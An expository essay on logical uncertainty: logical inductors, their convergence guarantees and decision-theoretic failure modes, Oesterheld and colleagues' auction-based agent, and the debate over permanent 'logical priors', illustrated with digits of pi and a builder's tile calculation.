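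Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose neither A nor B has a proof, but "A or B" does. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 together. Once "A or B" is on the list, every remaining labelling makes at least one of them true, so the shares are worth at least $10. A trader who could keep buying at these prices would exploit the market.

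Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can generate a logical inductor for any deductive process. Each day the program combines more traders into one large trader and looks for prices at which that trader neither buys nor sells. Such prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly. For example, a trader might buy a sentence that means "my price is below 50 cents" when its price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise. That trader would trade at every price. The definition therefore requires orders to change continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between.

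### What the criterion guarantees

Most proofs of theorems about logical inductors show that a trader could make unlimited money if the prices lacked the desired property.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could make unlimited profits by repeatedly buying at 40 and selling at 60. They also show that the prices obey the laws of probability in the limit. The prices of provable sentences approach $1, those of disprovable sentences approach $0, and if A provably implies B, the limiting price of B is at least that of A.

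A simpler program could achieve part of this by pricing every sentence at zero and changing the price to $1 when a proof is found. Logical inductors do better because they learn patterns before the proofs arrive. If a fast program writes out an endless series of provable sentences, one a day, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the proofs take longer and longer to find. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received one unproved formula after another from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he had good reason to trust the next one before he could prove it.

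Remote digits of pi follow no pattern that anyone knows how to exploit. Let the nth sentence be "this digit of pi is a 7", where the digit is too remote for anyone to calculate by day n. Suppose the market prices each new sentence at 15 cents. A trader who sells one share of each pays out $1 about one time in ten, so he gains about 5 cents a share on average. If the price were 5 cents, he could gain as much by buying. If he sized his bets carefully, he could exploit either market.

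The theorem applies only if the digits are pseudorandom, meaning that no rule available to the traders can select an infinite sequence of these sentences in which the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten. The price of the nth sentence on day n then approaches 10 cents. When the deductive process reaches that digit, the price moves to $0 or $1. A credence of 1/10 is sensible because, if the agent kept quoting any other price, someone who knew no more about the digits could make money from her.

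### Any single day can go wrong

These guarantees concern the limit as the number of days goes to infinity. A trader can gain only a finite amount in finitely many days, so changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, even to absurd values, leaves it a logical inductor.

On the day the builder orders her tiles, a logical inductor could therefore price "17 × 24 = 398", "17 × 24 = 408" and "5 tiles are enough" at 90 cents each, and each step of the correct calculation at 99 cents. The criterion requires only that such prices eventually improve, without setting a deadline, and Garrabrant and colleagues warn that convergence may take a very long time.

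Even a market with sensible prices can look poorly calibrated for long periods. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on sentences, where all the sentences in a group are true if a particular remote digit of pi is even and false otherwise. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for each sentence. But if the group of a billion sentences turns out to be true, then at least 90% of the sentences priced at 50 cents up to that point are true.

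Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and cannot prioritize the sentences that matter for a decision. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can achieve, and no useful estimate of how much computation a given task needs.

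The same work argues that a bounded agent's estimates can't be expected to obey the laws of probability, because making them do so takes computation. It criticizes Halpern and Pass for giving their agent a probability distribution over the outputs of programs that she hasn't finished running. Logical induction is more realistic on this point, since its probabilities have to obey those laws only in the limit.

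### Actions the agent never takes

A logical inductor gives an agent credences, but she still needs a rule for choosing actions. The obvious rule is to estimate the expected utility of each action on the assumption that she takes it, then pick the action with the highest estimate. The inductor's market can supply these estimates through conditional bets, which are called off if she doesn't take the action.

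Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows how this rule can fail in a very easy problem. In each round the agent can take 5 or 10, and her utility is a tenth of what she takes. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and uses it to hold the estimates at 0.5 for taking 5 and 0 for taking 10. The agent takes 5. The estimate for taking 5 is correct, and the bets on taking 10 don't count because she didn't take 10. The trader loses nothing and can do the same in every later round, so the agent may take 5 forever.

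The builder could get stuck in the same way. If she always orders 400 tiles, her market could imply forever that ordering 410 would cost her $500, because she would never place the order that could show otherwise.

One remedy is to make the agent explore. Whenever the market's probability that she will take some action falls below a small number ε, she takes that action. She then learns to take 10 in all but at most a fraction ε of the rounds. But exploring could be disastrous if one of the actions is dangerous.

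Garrabrant's deeper worry is that an action may have different results when the agent takes it to explore. Suppose her utility is

[the amount she takes + 100 × (the market's probability that she takes 5)] / 1,000

If she predictably takes 5, she gets about 0.105 each time, and if she predictably takes 10, she gets about 0.01. But the market can't predict when she will explore, so its probability in those rounds is the same whichever action she takes. She can therefore learn from exploring only that taking 10 adds 0.005, so she settles on 10 and misses the larger reward.

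### Following advice that keeps its promises

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid asking what an untaken action would have led to. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round, she chooses an option and estimates her reward, then sees only the reward for that option, a number from 0 to 1. A *hypothesis* is a rule that gives her a recommended option and a promised reward, such as "Order 410 tiles and expect 0.9."

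The agent is rational in their sense, relative to a given set of hypotheses, if she meets two requirements:

1. *She does not overestimate.* Over a long enough series, the average of her estimates exceeds the average of her rewards by no more than any small amount you care to name.
2. *She covers every hypothesis in the set.* If a hypothesis promises more than her own estimate in infinitely many rounds, she must have tested it by doing what it recommends, and its record must fall towards minus infinity over the rounds in which she rejects it.

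The record of a hypothesis is

the sum, over all rounds in which she tests it, of (her reward − the promised reward)

Suppose the builder tiles one 17 by 24 floor after another, again with $500 for each, and her reward is the amount left over divided by $100. Ordering 400 tiles earns 0.5, and ordering 410 earns 0.9. With her original credences, she expects to have $95 left over if she orders 400, so she estimates the reward at 0.95. If she never changes this estimate, she overestimates by 0.45 every time and breaks the first requirement.

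She can't simply lower her estimate to 0.5 and keep ordering 400, because "order 410 and expect 0.9" would then give a higher estimate than hers in every round, and she would have to test it. Ordering 410 earns exactly 0.9 in each test, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero and she can't keep rejecting it. Her estimate must therefore rise to at least 0.9 in all but finitely many rounds. To avoid overestimating, she has to earn that much on average, which she can do only by ordering 410 almost every time.

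The same reasoning applies to bets on pi. Suppose each round offers a choice between a remote binary digit of pi, which pays 0 or 1, and a sure amount that varies. The hypothesis "take the digit and expect 0.49" earns more on average than it promises, as long as nobody can predict the digits, and "take the sure amount" always earns exactly what it promises. An agent who covers both, along with similar hypotheses that promise amounts closer to 0.5, learns to take the digit when the sure amount is below 0.5 and to take the sure amount when it is above 0.5.

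### An auction between hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a computable agent can meet both requirements by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or the balance of its account, whichever is lower. The highest bid determines the agent's choice and her estimate. She then subtracts that bid from the winner's account and adds the reward.

Suppose "order 400 and expect 0.95" and "order 410 and expect 0.9" each start with a balance of 2. The first wins three auctions and loses 0.45 in each, leaving it with 0.65. The second then outbids it and breaks even in every round. Both also receive small allowances that add up without limit, so "order 400" will eventually win again. But the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, and these failed tests become rare.

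An agent who covers every hypothesis that a computer can work out within some time limit needs slightly more time than that herself. Otherwise, one of those hypotheses could calculate what she is about to do, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1 for it. She would never take the recommended option, so she would never test the hypothesis.

The other main theorems describe how well such an agent does in the long run:

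- If she can quickly identify an option that is sure to pay at least a certain amount in each round, her average reward is at least the average of those amounts. She therefore can't keep losing money that she could easily have kept. In the offer that pays more for whatever her own program doesn't choose, she learns to take the sure 1/2.
- If an option's rewards are unpredictable to her but have an average that she can calculate, her own average reward is at least as high.
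- Two such agents who play a game against each other can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than she could guarantee on her own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, they can learn to cooperate.

This theory uses neither a probability distribution over worlds, possible or impossible, nor the rewards of options that the agent didn't choose. Many theories of repeated choice judge an agent by her *regret*, which is how much more reward she would have got from the best option. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this standard because it can favour the worse result. Suppose the first option is worth 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent picks it, and the second is always worth p/4 more than the first. If she always picks the first, she gets 3/4 with a regret of 1/4, whereas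 if she always picks the second, she gets only 1/4 but has no regret.

Because the theory does without a distribution, it can explain how the builder comes to order 410 tiles but doesn't describe what she believes about 17 × 24. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version could also make an agent's beliefs fit together the way logical induction does. The agent also considers only the reward in the current round, so she won't accept a loss now to do better later.

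### Should a refuted possibility still count?

A logical inductor's price for "17 × 24 = 398" goes to zero once the deductive process has refuted it. But some decision theorists argue that an agent should sometimes keep acting as if a refuted possibility still had weight.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* starts with an offer from a reliable predictor that has calculated the millionth digit of pi. If the digit is odd, the predictor gives you $10,000, provided you would have paid $100 had it been even. If it is even, the predictor asks you for the $100. Once you check the digit and find that it is even, paying seems to be a pure loss.

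But imagine that you had to write a program to deal with the predictor for you, at a time when you couldn't calculate the digit. The program will be able to calculate it, so all you have to decide is whether it should pay when the digit is even. This amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If you give each a probability of 1/2, the bet is worth

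1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950

So you should write a program that pays, even though it will have a proof by then that the digit is even. If you also think you should act as you would have programmed yourself to act, you should pay too. The post concludes that an agent may need a permanent "logical prior", a set of initial probabilities for mathematical claims that she keeps using no matter what she later proves. It calls this conclusion startling because she might have to make sacrifices for the sake of worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

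The post adapts a puzzle from Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. In the puzzle, a digit of pi determines which of two machines controls the universe. One wants only paperclips and the other wants only staples. The machine in control can make 10^10 of what it wants or 10^20 of what the other wants. Before either knows the digit, both would gain from agreeing that whichever machine gets control will hand it to the other, since each would then have a 1/2 chance of 10^20 instead of a 1/2 chance of 10^10. Once the paperclip machine has calculated the digit and has control, keeping to the deal would leave it with no paperclips.

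Several readers of the post rejected its argument. One objected that the offer makes no sense if the digit is odd, because the predictor must then work out what you would do after verifying that it is even, and a correct check could never show that an odd digit is even. A possible answer is to have the predictor compare the lengths of proofs. If "the digit is even, so you pay" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is even, so you don't pay", the predictor assumes that you would pay. But the result then depends on how hard the digit is to calculate, and another reader asked why an agent should lose money because a digit has a short proof.

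Another objection is that calculating a digit differs from seeing how a coin lands. A coin that lands tails could have landed heads, but when you calculate a digit, you learn that some of the situations you planned for could never have occurred. On this view, your original plan was based on a mistake about what was possible, so you shouldn't pay.

Garrabrant's other obstacle is that a permanent prior is hard to combine with logical induction. In his example, the agent knows whether a random bit is 0 or 1, but a powerful predictor doesn't. The agent can again take 5 or 10, but if the bit is 1, she also gets a large reward to the extent that the predictor expects her to take 5 when the bit is 0. With his numbers, taking 5 when the bit is 0 and 10 when it is 1 yields an average of 0.0575, while always taking 10 yields 0.01. But once the agent knows the bit is 0, taking 5 does not benefit her,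 so she learns to take 10.

An agent with a fixed prior could choose the plan that is best according to that prior and follow it whatever she learned. An agent who relies on a logical inductor can't do this, because the inductor's prices don't come from a fixed prior. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes a series of attempts to solve a variant of Wei Dai's problem, ending with an idea that seemed to work.

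The case for a permanent prior is also much weaker when the initial probabilities are a mistake. Odds of 1/2 on the millionth digit of pi are the best anyone can offer without being able to calculate it, but the builder's credence of 0.9 in 398 came from a slip. Suppose a predictor offers her $100 if the product is 398, provided that she would pay $100 if it is 408. By her original credences, the offer is worth 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $100 = $80. If she treated those credences as permanent, she would pay $100 every time she got this offer, even after working out on paper that the answer is 408.
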